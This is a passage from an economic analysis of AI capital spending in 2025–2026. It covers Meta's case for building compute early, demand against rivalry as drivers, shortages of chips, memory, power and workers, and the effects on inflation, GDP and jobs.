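Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has explained his reasoning more openly than the others. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said that some people expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) within a few years, and others in five to seven years or longer. He wanted to build early enough for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the compute to improve its advertising and recommendations, or sell some of it. In the worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early, take "some loss and depreciation", and grow into the capacity. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) quotes him as saying on the same call, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting."

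The argument rests on a shortage of capacity costing more than a surplus, and it holds even for a company with no rivals. Suppose surplus capacity would cost a company $20 billion in depreciation, while a shortage would cost it $100 billion in lost business. It should then build whenever the chance of needing the capacity is above one in six. Rivalry strengthens the argument by raising the cost of a shortage, because customers who can't get service from one company go to another.

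Zuckerberg's fallback of selling spare compute is risky because, if superintelligence arrives late, every company that built for the optimistic case will have spare capacity at the same time, and the price will fall when Meta wants to sell. Using the compute for Meta's own advertising business is safer, since that doesn't depend on finding a buyer.

A year later, Zuckerberg described how uncertain the bet had been. On the podcast of John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, he recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to write a check for "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before Meta had seen the new models, according to the transcript Cheeky Pint (2026) published in *Muse Wonder*. When Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, his chief AI officer, whether he was sure it would work, Wang answered that this wasn't clear at all, Dina (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B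 on AI without knowing it would work*. Li had repeatedly warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", a phrase Witman (2026) quotes in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

Meta has behaved as a company in a race would. It committed the money without knowing what it would get, and it didn't cut back when progress was slow. Dina reports that by July 2026 Zuckerberg had told staff that work on AI agents had not sped up as expected. Meta raised the low end of its capex guidance that same month and again in October.

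His stated beliefs fit less well. According to 华尔街见闻, Zuckerberg is convinced that AI won't be a winner-take-all market. He had expressed a milder view in October 2025, when he said that the best company at each capability would get much of its value, but doubted that any one company would be the best at all of them. That describes several contests with several winners rather than an existential race. Li went further in July 2026, when she told analysts that Meta could serve valuable AI products to its users and advertisers even if its models weren't on the frontier, although being there would open new markets. In terms of the two-company game, she was saying that the company in second place would still do well. She had a reason to say so, because investors were asking what they would get for their money.

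Amazon's executives gave a different reason for spending on their October 2026 call. In passages Fitzgerald quotes, they called the present a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and predicted that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. They thought AWS could reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years. They admitted that spreading the capital spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but said the opportunity didn't allow it. According to Fitzgerald, nobody on Amazon's or Google's call mentioned superintelligence.

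That count is only modest evidence against the premise about beliefs. Executives are speaking to investors on these calls, and a forecast of cloud revenue is easier to defend to them than a prediction about the future of civilization. The co-CIOs also ascribed that belief to only some of the companies. Hassabis and Amodei do talk about their work in such terms, but Amazon's management, which plans to spend more in 2026 than any of the other three, justifies its spending by citing its customers.

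### Customer demand as the simpler explanation

Companies that can sell everything they build will build more, whether or not they are racing each other. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this explanation. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). Microsoft was still short of capacity in October. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand", and that other companies were offering to buy Meta's compute for well above what Meta had paid.

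Strong demand changes the two-company game. A company that can always sell its capacity gets a higher payoff from accelerating, even when its rival accelerates too. Suppose the payoff to each company when both accelerate rises from 1 to 4, while the company in second place gets 2. Both companies accelerate, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but each now gets more than the 3 it would get if both held. They are growing with their market, and neither would gain from an agreement to stop.

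Demand and rivalry are hard to separate because the companies competing in AI are also customers. OpenAI rents computing from Microsoft's cloud, so when OpenAI spends more to keep up with Google, Microsoft sees higher demand. Even when a cloud company is responding to ordinary orders, rivalry can be the underlying cause of those orders.

Meta is the best test of this argument, because it had no cloud business when it planned its 2026 budget. Li said in October 2025 that spending would rise in 2026 for the new superintelligence laboratory, for the AI behind Meta's existing apps, and for purposes unrelated to AI, and that the laboratory's needs were growing the most. The laboratory had no frontier model to sell then, so customer orders can't explain that part of the increase. But even Meta had an ordinary business reason for some of the growth. Zuckerberg said that the apps and the advertising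 business were "compute-starved", and a year later he said that the investments were "paying off" (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

A fall in demand would test the argument from rivalry better than anything that happened in 2026. If the companies kept raising their budgets as orders weakened, the argument would look strong, but if they cut back together, demand was probably the main cause of the spending. Microsoft's readiness to slow its chip purchases if demand changes is hard to reconcile with the claim that it must keep spending to avoid falling behind.

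### Apple and the cheap followers

Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, has joined the AI race on a far smaller scale. Its capex in fiscal 2025 was about $13 billion, a tenth of Amazon's. In January 2026 it agreed to base its next models on Google's Gemini instead of relying only on its own.

This makes sense if some companies would lose more than others by coming second. Apple controls the iPhone, which many people use to reach AI services, so it can license a model from whichever developer is ahead. Meta is in the opposite position. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple’s terms*, connects Meta's spending with its wish not to depend on another company's platform again. Meta also hopes that its AI agents will shop on people's behalf, which could disrupt the advertising that pays for everything else it does. If agents are going to replace some of that advertising,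 Meta would rather own the agents than lose the business to another company.

Apple's case therefore refutes the argument as a rule for all large companies, but not for companies that could lose their main business to a rival's AI. Jensen and Sekhon expect more companies to face that threat. They predict a "Barnes & Noble moment", named after the bookseller that Amazon undercut, when a large company outside the AI industry sees that a competitor using AI is about to destroy its business. After that, they think, every business will have to spend heavily to adopt AI. But that money would mostly go toward buying AI services and reorganizing work around them, rather than racing to build the best model.

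Cheap imitation is a more serious threat to the argument. Several developers, most of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best have trailed the leading closed models by some months, at a much lower price. If a leader can charge extra for its model only until a follower catches up, the prize is the profit it earns before then. If the lead is worth $200 billion a year and lasts six months, the prize is $100 billion. By the contest formula, four companies would together spend $75 billion competing for it, about a tenth of what the big four plan to spend in 2026.

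But followers need compute too. Jensen and Sekhon point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model trailed Gemini 3 because of a smaller pretraining run, and it announced plans for larger ones. A lead of a few months may also bring the leaders more than extra sales, if they can use their best models to develop the next ones faster. In that case a short lead could grow instead of disappearing, and premises 1 and 2 would still hold.

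Open-weight models also threaten some kinds of spending much more than others. A customer who downloads a free model still has to run it somewhere, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out computers for that. Cheaper models may increase that business by attracting more users. The companies with the most to lose are those that count on earning more from their own models than from the computers that run them. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that he expected selling intelligence to keep a "significantly higher margin" than selling compute, but competitors that follow with cheap models would take that extra margin away.

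## Physical limits and rising prices

The three co-CIOs predicted that shortages of chips, electricity and scientists would eventually stop the growth in AI spending, and would raise prices in the meantime. The two predictions conflict at first, because a shortage usually raises spending before it limits it. If a factory can make only 100 chips and buyers bid the price up from $1 to $4, they spend four times as much and get no more chips. A shortage reduces spending only when other purchases are useless without the missing item. A company that can't get electricity for a new data center has no reason to take delivery of servers for it. In 2026 the memory shortage mostly raised spending, while late data centers and missing power connections held it back.

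### Advanced chips and packaging

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. It first prints the circuits on silicon wafers, using processes known as 3nm and 2nm, then joins processors and memory in a single package with a technique called CoWoS. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that both steps were short of capacity in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of what there was. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, had called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

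*TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts TSMC's packaging capacity at about 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and its 2028 target at 260,000, which is growth of 41% a year. Much of the increase may come in 2027, since *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) describes market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month that year. New packaging machines took at least seven to nine months to arrive.

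A new plant takes three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). The same article explains that wafer counts overstate the gain because the machines finish fewer packages per hour as chips get larger and each package holds more memory. TSMC was reportedly considering a 20% price rise for packaging in October (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

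### Memory

AI servers use DRAM to hold the data their processors are working on. The research firm Counterpoint estimated that DRAM makers took in nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price had therefore risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. Some of that increase may come from a shift toward more expensive kinds of DRAM, but most of it must come from higher prices for the same kinds.

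The cloud companies are paying much of the bill for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47% of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when it expected their total capex to rise by 50%. These figures imply that the companies would spend 9% less on everything else in 2027, including processors and buildings, which is hard to believe given how much they plan to build. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast for memory sales, so the 68% is probably too high.

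In July the bank UBS expected demand for memory to outpace supply by 17 percentage points through 2027, according to Zafar (2026), in *UBS doubles its DRAM price forecast as memory demand outpaces supply*. Manufacturers are causing part of the scarcity by choice. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that they were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected the leading makers to supply 30% to 50% less DRAM over the next two to three quarters. A cut that large is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's figures, which show a slight rise in total shipments, but it may describe the supply left for smaller buyers.

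Still, the price increases are expected to slow. According to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026, 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded, prices would rise between 8% and 31% over 2027.

The flash memory shortage may end much sooner. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected flash contract prices to rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026. But TrendForce now considers the flash market oversupplied and predicts falling prices from the second quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). If that is right, one of the year's worst shortages will become a surplus within about six months,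 while AI spending is still growing.

### Grid connections and turbines

Electricity takes longer to secure. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a British data center planned by Nscale, a company that rents out AI computing, after grid delays pushed reliable power into the 2030s (Jones (2026), in *Microsoft Drops Nscale AI Data Center After UK Power Delays*), by which time chips designed in 2026 will be long out of date.

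Developers who can't wait for the grid often try to generate their own power with gas turbines, but those are scarce too. GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of turbine orders and reservations. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The company planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026 and 24 by 2028. At the 2026 rate, the orders would take four years to fill. Many of them come from ordinary power companies. Turbine output would grow about 10% a year, far more slowly than chip packaging.

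The largest companies have still added a lot of capacity. Microsoft opened 88 data centers in the year to June 2026 and added a gigawatt in the last three months of that period, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). The Business Index's *Microsoft's Lost Clients Expose A Global AI Compute Shortage* (2026) reports that the company plans to triple its capacity to more than 38 gigawatts by 2032. That is growth of about 20% a year over six years, half the pace of the past two years. Companies often revise such plans upward, and newer chips do more work per watt, so compute can grow faster than power. But if capacity grows roughly as planned, Microsoft can't keep its spending growing at close to the 2026 rate unless it pays far more for each gigawatt.

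### Skilled staff

Data centers are short of electricians and other construction workers, and the laboratories are competing for a small number of AI researchers.

Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade association, estimated in January 2026 that the construction industry would need 349,000 additional workers that year. The figure covers all construction, and the association has an interest in making the shortage look large. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, so higher wages will at first mostly draw workers away from other projects.

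The three co-CIOs list scientists among the limits to capex, which is a little odd, because researchers' pay is an operating cost. A shortage of scientists would slow spending on data centers only indirectly, if companies had more compute than they knew how to use, and nothing in 2026 suggests they do. Meta rebuilt its research staff within about a year by paying enough, but the industry as a whole can't fix a shortage that way. It has to train new people, which takes years.

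### Data centers that open late

Late deliveries kept Microsoft's capex below forecast in its third quarter, the clearest case of supply holding spending down. The October earnings call was the third on which Hood had mentioned such delays, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*.

Microsoft did not name the suppliers, but ServerNews' *У необлачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) summarizes a Business Insider investigation that points to two of Microsoft's "neoclouds", newer companies that specialize in renting out AI compute. One is IREN, which is building four data centers in Texas under a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. Satellite images from October 21 showed that one of the four still had no backup generators or cooling systems.

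The other is Nebius, whose New Jersey site has had trouble getting permits, first for its generators and then for the fuel cells meant to replace them. About 140 megawatts of capacity there may be delayed into 2027. Across the industry, 30–50% of the data center capacity planned for 2026 may open in 2027 or later. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by midyear, construction had begun at only half of the sites due to open by December.

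Physical scarcity does not explain all of this. IREN blamed a customer's design change as well as its suppliers' schedules, and CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked it for better networking equipment (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026)). IREN also faced higher borrowing costs. Some Microsoft executives had come to regret the neocloud deals, according to a Bloomberg report cited by 信報財經新聞, and the company was leaving projects it considered risky. Permits, redesigns and expensive loans can delay a data center as much as a missing turbine can, but they are easier to fix.

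### Compute "will have to be rationed"

The three returned to the shortage in their next quarterly letter, which Bridgewater condensed as *The Accelerating Resource Grabs in AI and Modern Mercantilism*. The condensed version is undated, but Jensen made the same argument in a client call on April 22, 2026, according to Bridgewater's *Modern Mercantilism* page.

Bridgewater wrote that the laboratories' bet on ever more compute had succeeded. AI agents such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code were generating significant profits, and businesses were adopting them so fast that demand for inference had surged. Bridgewater expected too little compute to both serve these users and train the next generation of models, so compute "will have to be rationed".

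A developer could run short of compute within a year even as its capacity grows. Suppose it uses 60 units of compute to serve customers and 40 for training. Over a year, its total capacity grows 41%, to 141 units, while its customers' needs double to 120. If it serves them all, it has 21 units left for training, about half of what it had before. To keep 40 units for training, it would have to turn some customers away.

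The choice companies make would help show why they are spending. A company that fears falling behind its rivals would likely prioritize training, while one mainly responding to demand would likely prioritize serving its customers.

There is good evidence of rationing, but it concerns a different choice from the one Bridgewater described. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that in July Microsoft was giving chips to Copilot, its own AI assistant, before the customers of its cloud business, Azure. According to The Business Index, by September Microsoft had turned away paying clients and lost ground to Amazon. Microsoft was choosing between its own products and outside customers, both of which use inference. The choice Bridgewater described would arise mainly at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which say little about how they divide their compute.

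Cloud providers can also ration compute by raising prices. Around the end of September, Microsoft announced higher prices for some virtual machines (rented shares of a server) and storage in certain regions, and for older kinds of virtual machine. Kinane (2026), in *Azure capacity constraints in Europe*, connects the announcement with shortages that he expects European customers to face for years. Despite the shortages, Azure's revenue grew 48% in the third quarter (Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*).

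### From expensive memory to inflation

Inflation is a rise in the general level of prices. When one product becomes more expensive, the effect on consumer inflation depends on how much of their money households spend on it:

contribution to inflation = weight in the index × percentage price rise

Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the US consumer price index, and computers and related equipment about 0.4%. Using these rounded weights:

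| | Weight | Effect of a 10% rise | Effect of a 50% rise | Rise needed to add 1 point to inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2.5% | 0.25 points | 1.25 points | 40% |
| Computers and related equipment | 0.4% | 0.04 points | 0.2 points | 250% |

Even the sharp rise in memory prices would add little to inflation. Suppose a $1,000 laptop contained $50 of memory. If memory now costs 4.5 times as much, and the manufacturer passes on exactly that increase, the laptop costs $1,175. A 17.5% rise in all computer prices would add 0.07 percentage points to inflation. Phones, cars and game consoles also contain memory, so the full effect is larger, but it would still be a fraction of a point.

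People who buy memory by itself feel much more of the increase. A 32-gigabyte kit for a desktop computer cost about $675 in the United States in November 2026, and the price was still rising, according to *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026). Other people don't buy at all, and Microsoft's sales of devices and Windows licenses fell 22% in the third quarter, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed on the cost of memory and storage. The inflation rate doesn't capture the loss to a household that keeps an old laptop for another year.

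The effect also fades unless prices keep rising. If DRAM prices stay high through 2028 but stop rising, they will add nothing further to inflation once manufacturers have passed on the cost.

Electricity matters more because its weight in the consumer price index is about six times as large. Electricity prices rose 6.7% in 2025, while consumer prices as a whole rose 2.7%, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. If electricity prices had risen only as fast as other prices, inflation would have been 0.1 percentage points lower. Data centers can account for only part of that difference, since utilities were also replacing old lines, repairing storm damage and paying more for natural gas.

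Regional effects can be much stronger. PJM runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, including Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. It uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion, or about 40%, of the cost of the December 2025 auction to existing and planned data centers. Customers will start paying for that in June 2027, so much of the effect on household bills is still to come.

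In February 2026 Jensen made a narrower prediction than the one in the January letter: AI capex would raise inflation in technology and communications equipment and in electricity prices in some regions. The memory figures support the equipment prediction, and the PJM auction supports the electricity one. The January letter's warning that inflation from the construction "could get out of hand" is much broader. Increases in these few prices can't cause that by themselves, because households that pay more for power without earning more have less to spend on other things, which holds other prices down.

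Inflation would become general only if total spending exceeded what the economy can produce, or if businesses widely passed on higher costs. Central banks can resist both by raising interest rates, so the co-CIOs' worry depends on their other claim, that central banks will hesitate to raise them while workers are struggling.

Economists also disagree about when AI will start to lower prices. Kevin Warsh, President Trump's choice in January 2026 to lead the Federal Reserve, argued in November 2025 that AI would be a significant force for lower inflation because it would raise productivity. The co-CIOs agree that AI will eventually have this effect, but they fear an inflationary phase first. If productivity rises quickly, that phase could be short or barely noticeable.

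### Tariffs and the war in Iran

The overall inflation rate for 2026 is a poor test of the co-CIOs' claim about AI, because two other forces were raising prices. One was the tariffs and duplicated factories of modern mercantilism, which the co-CIOs had named in their January letter. The other was the war in Iran, which came after the letter. In the spring, Bridgewater expected the resulting commodity shock to last for some time because shipments would resume slowly.

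Individual prices are easier to interpret. American tariffs can raise laptop prices in the US, but they can't explain why memory makers charge buyers around the world several times as much as before. Oil produces less than 1% of US electricity, so an oil shock affects households mostly through gasoline and transport. It does little to explain higher power bills in Virginia, although a war that disrupts natural gas shipments can affect those bills somewhat.

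Other price increases have overlapping causes. Tariffs on steel, aluminum and copper make transformers and power lines more expensive, and utilities need more of both because of data centers. Nobody can divide the resulting price rise neatly between AI and trade policy.

### Why the shortages may ease

The amount of compute needed for a given task keeps falling. In 2024, researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement falls by about 65% a year. If the same were true of all AI work, people would have to use AI 2.8 times as much each year to keep demand for compute level.

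So far, demand for AI has grown faster than efficiency. Developers have used efficiency gains to build more capable models, and cheaper answers have attracted more users. Greater efficiency would relieve the shortage only if people ran out of profitable uses for AI, which would be a limit on demand.

High prices also encourage more supply. TSMC's customers are turning to other packaging companies, such as Amkor, and Intel offers a rival technique. Pritchard reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to fall in 2028. If shortages end and prices fall, capex could grow more slowly in dollars even if companies buy more machines than ever, and the forecast of exponential spending could fail.

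A large new electricity customer can lower other people's bills. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to maintain and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, so users pay a grid charge of $100 per megawatt-hour. If a group of data centers uses another 2.5 million megawatt-hours and the grid needs no expansion, the charge falls to $80 for everyone. But if connecting them adds $400 million a year for new lines and substations, the charge rises to $112. Existing customers gain only if the expansion costs less than $250 million a year, or if the data centers pay the extra cost.

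Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that the American states where electricity use had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, which fits the first case. But their data ended in 2024, when many grids still had spare capacity. The PJM auction looks more like the second case.

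## Economic growth, jobs and household incomes

In January, Bridgewater's three co-CIOs suspected "a uniquely large gap" between GDP growth and the weaker conditions most households face. AI spending could cause such a gap only if it added a lot to GDP but little to employment and pay. The 2026 evidence that it adds little to employment is stronger than the evidence that it adds a lot to GDP.

### How data-center spending enters GDP

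Statisticians usually calculate GDP by adding up what people, companies and governments buy:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. When Microsoft buys a server from a factory in Taiwan, the purchase raises I. But US GDP measures only domestic production, so the server's price is also counted in M and subtracted, which leaves GDP unchanged. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) therefore describes imports as "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP".

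Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, assumes that close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment and about 10% of the construction for American data centers come from abroad. The table applies his shares to $100 of spending, using an illustrative split between the three categories.

| | Spending | Imported share | Imports | Added to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
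| Computers | $70 | 90% | $63 | $7 |
| Communications equipment | $10 | 80% | $8 | $2 |
| Construction | $20 | 10% | $2 | $18 |
| **Total** | **$100** | **73%** | **$73** | **$27** |

Construction makes up a fifth of the spending but two-thirds of what that spending adds to GDP. Furman uses an imported share of 75% for the whole build-out and thinks the true figure could be higher. Monroe (2026) reports in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses’ import growth in 2025* that AI-related goods drove the growth in American companies' imported supplies that year, and that tariffs have so far failed to change where companies buy.

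How much AI spending adds to GDP growth depends on how much it rises from the year before. A company that spends $100 billion this year and $100 billion next year adds nothing to next year's growth. The four hyperscalers plan to spend about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to 1% of US GDP. If they spent all of that increase in the United States and three-quarters of it paid for imports, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to US growth.

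### Bridgewater's estimates

In *The AI Boom Has Reached a More Dangerous Phase*, the December 2025 edition of the firm's newsletter, Jensen attributed "roughly one-third" of US growth in 2025 to AI. In February 2026 he estimated that AI had added 50 basis points (0.5 percentage points) to growth in 2025 and expected it to add 100 in 2026. The two figures for 2025 are close but don't quite agree. The economy grew by about 2% that year, so a third of growth would be nearly 0.7 points, while 0.5 points is about a quarter.

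Bridgewater's estimate for 2026 changed more. The firm's page *Artificial Intelligence* lists a January 7 report by Jensen and two colleagues, which the investment site Buyside Digest summarizes as predicting a boost of 1.4 points in 2026 and 1.5 in 2027. About a month later, Jensen's estimate for 2026 was 1 point, even though the hyperscalers had just raised their spending plans far above what analysts expected. The estimate therefore probably depends heavily on assumptions about imports and about what counts as AI.

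In July 2026 the three co-CIOs wrote in Bridgewater's *From Our CIOs* that AI capex was driving "roughly a quarter of global growth". Imports don't reduce this global figure, because the production that the United States subtracts is counted in the countries that export it, such as Taiwan and South Korea. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so growth of 3% adds $3.6 trillion, and a quarter of that is $900 billion. TrendForce expects the nine companies it tracks to raise their capex by about $490 billion in 2026. To reach a quarter, Bridgewater must also be counting a lot of spending by others, such as smaller cloud companies, power suppliers and chip factories.

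### Why other estimates differ so much

The highest estimates seem to be based on the level of spending rather than its growth. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, cited a Morgan Stanley report to argue that AI capital spending would add about 2.5% to GDP growth in 2026 and over 3% in 2027, according to Stocktwits' *AI Spending Surge Could Add 3% To US GDP*. The bank had forecast that five hyperscalers would spend $805 billion in 2026, or 2.5% of US GDP. But they had already spent about half that much in 2025. Only the increase, about 1.2% of GDP before subtracting imports, can add to growth.

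Another estimate of the contribution to growth is high because it does not subtract imported equipment. In September 2025 Furman calculated that without investment in information processing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% in the first half of that year (Fortune, 2025). The technology lobby CCIA cites the same work for its claim that the "data center buildout" represented 92% of growth. Furman's categories also include all business software and office computers.

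Market Realist's *Bridgewater CIOs warn AI spending wave could have a major effect* (2026) reports a January 2026 calculation by the research firm MRB Partners. AI-related investment added about 0.9 percentage points to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025 before subtracting imports, and 0.4 to 0.5 points, or 20–25% of all growth, after subtracting them. Prajakta Bhide, who wrote the MRB report, called the idea that GDP would have slumped without AI "simply not true". Consumer spending had contributed more. Her net figure matches Jensen's 0.5 points for 2025, though she included software. Most of that software is written in the US, and many companies would have bought some of it without AI.

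Furman's November 2026 estimate is much lower, partly because he compared the economy with one in which the boom had never happened. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and counted only the spending on data centers and their equipment that exceeded its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026 this extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of it went on imported equipment. In the model, the Federal Reserve also responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which hold back housing and other investment. After accounting for these effects, he estimated that the build-out had raised GDP by a total of about 0.3% since mid-2024, or less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year.

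Bridgewater's figures for 2025 and the first three quarters of 2026 add up to about 1.25 points, four times Furman's estimate of the net effect and close to his 1.3% before subtracting imports. The firm hasn't published its method, but it may subtract few imports or include software and power plants, which Furman leaves out. Official statistics can't resolve the difference because they have no category for AI. Economists have to construct one from other categories, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) explains.

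Furman's estimate of 0.3% leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which would raise GDP in a different way. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI capital spending dominates American growth.

### The third quarter of 2026

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, twice the pace of the second. The government raised its first estimate of 3.4% because consumer spending and AI-fueled business investment were both stronger than it had thought (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Investment in equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%, while rising imports took about 2.6 percentage points off growth (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*).

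Importing AI equipment doesn't by itself lower GDP, because the equipment adds as much to investment as it subtracts through imports. Analysts at the Russian firm Euler attributed about 1.5 points of the import drag to AI equipment, but this doesn't support the Russian newspaper Kommersant's (2026) conclusion that AI investment was holding back growth. Importers also brought in some of the equipment early to avoid a tariff due on December 4.

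The economist Menzie Chinn found in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. Nearly all of the 4.3% growth therefore came from other sources. Consumer spending, which makes up a little over two-thirds of GDP, grew at a rate of 4.2% and so accounted for almost 3 percentage points, though some of what consumers bought was also imported.

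AI has changed the composition of investment more clearly than the total. Business investment is at its highest share of GDP since 1982, according to Furman. But excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centers and power fell 13% after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22%. Home building also shrank in the third quarter, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to data centers. These figures fit Bridgewater's word "misshapen" well, although higher interest rates would have hurt home builders even without AI.

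### Jobs from building and running data centers

In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that would employ up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 500 people once it opened. That is $20 million of investment for each permanent job. The construction jobs would last only a few years. Even if all 5,000 workers stayed for five years, that would be 25,000 years of work, or $400,000 of investment for each year of work.

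CCIA's figures give a similar result. The lobby opposes a tax on data centers that it thinks would reduce construction by $90 billion a year and threaten 243,000 jobs, or one job for every $370,000 a year. The whole US economy produces about $200,000 of GDP per job, so data-center investment supports only about half as many jobs per dollar as the average, even though CCIA has an incentive to make the number of jobs look large. Imported servers explain much of the difference, since the people who build them work in Asia and Mexico.

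Bridgewater was right that the build-out needs few workers per dollar, but a few extra jobs are still better for workers than none. In Furman's simulation, the build-out had lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 170,000 people, by the third quarter of 2026, even after accounting for jobs lost in housing and other industries because of higher interest rates. An electrician who moves from a canceled warehouse to a data center may earn more. People in places without data centers, or in trades that data centers don't need, are more likely to lose out.

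### Whether AI is replacing workers

AI capex could also hurt workers indirectly, by paying for systems that do their jobs. In June 2026, Bridgewater found little sign of this so far. In *Assessing AI's Near-Term Effects on the Labor Market*, Jensen called the risk that AI would displace many more workers in 2026 "modest". Fewer than 20% of American companies had told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in any part of their business in the previous two weeks. More than 90% of the companies using AI reported no effect on their number of employees over six months. Among the rest, more had added staff because of AI than had cut staff.

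Jensen gave several reasons why this might last for a while. Scarce compute made AI expensive and sometimes unreliable, which discouraged companies from depending on it. Job postings for software engineers were rising because companies needed people to put the new systems to use. Businesses tend to replace workers when sales fall, but sales were growing in more than 80% of sectors. The industries whose revenues he considered most vulnerable to AI employed only about 15% of workers. Still, he called later displacement of workers "one of the most plausible downside risks."

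The survey's percentages count companies, and most companies are small, so a few large employers could cut many jobs without changing the percentages much. The survey also can't show how many young people a company would have hired without AI. Federal Reserve staff found some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations but judged the overall effect on the labor market small and mixed (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Executives in another survey said their gains from AI came mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *AI, Productivity, and Work*).

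Companies are adopting AI gradually. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of companies were using AI at the end of 2025, according to Census data. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the Census figure had reached a quarter of companies by December 2026. In computing and publishing, it was above 60%. Layoffs were still historically low in the third quarter, and hiring was moderate.

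Jensen's June analysis also differs from the January letter on the labor market. In December he had called the labor market "still-weak", and in January the three co-CIOs expected its weakness to discourage central banks from raising interest rates. By June he saw "a relatively balanced employment picture". Part of the earlier weakness had little to do with demand for workers. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) pointed out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation and labor force growth were both near zero in 2025. When the labor force barely grows, unemployment can stay level even if employers add almost no jobs.

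### Labor's share of income

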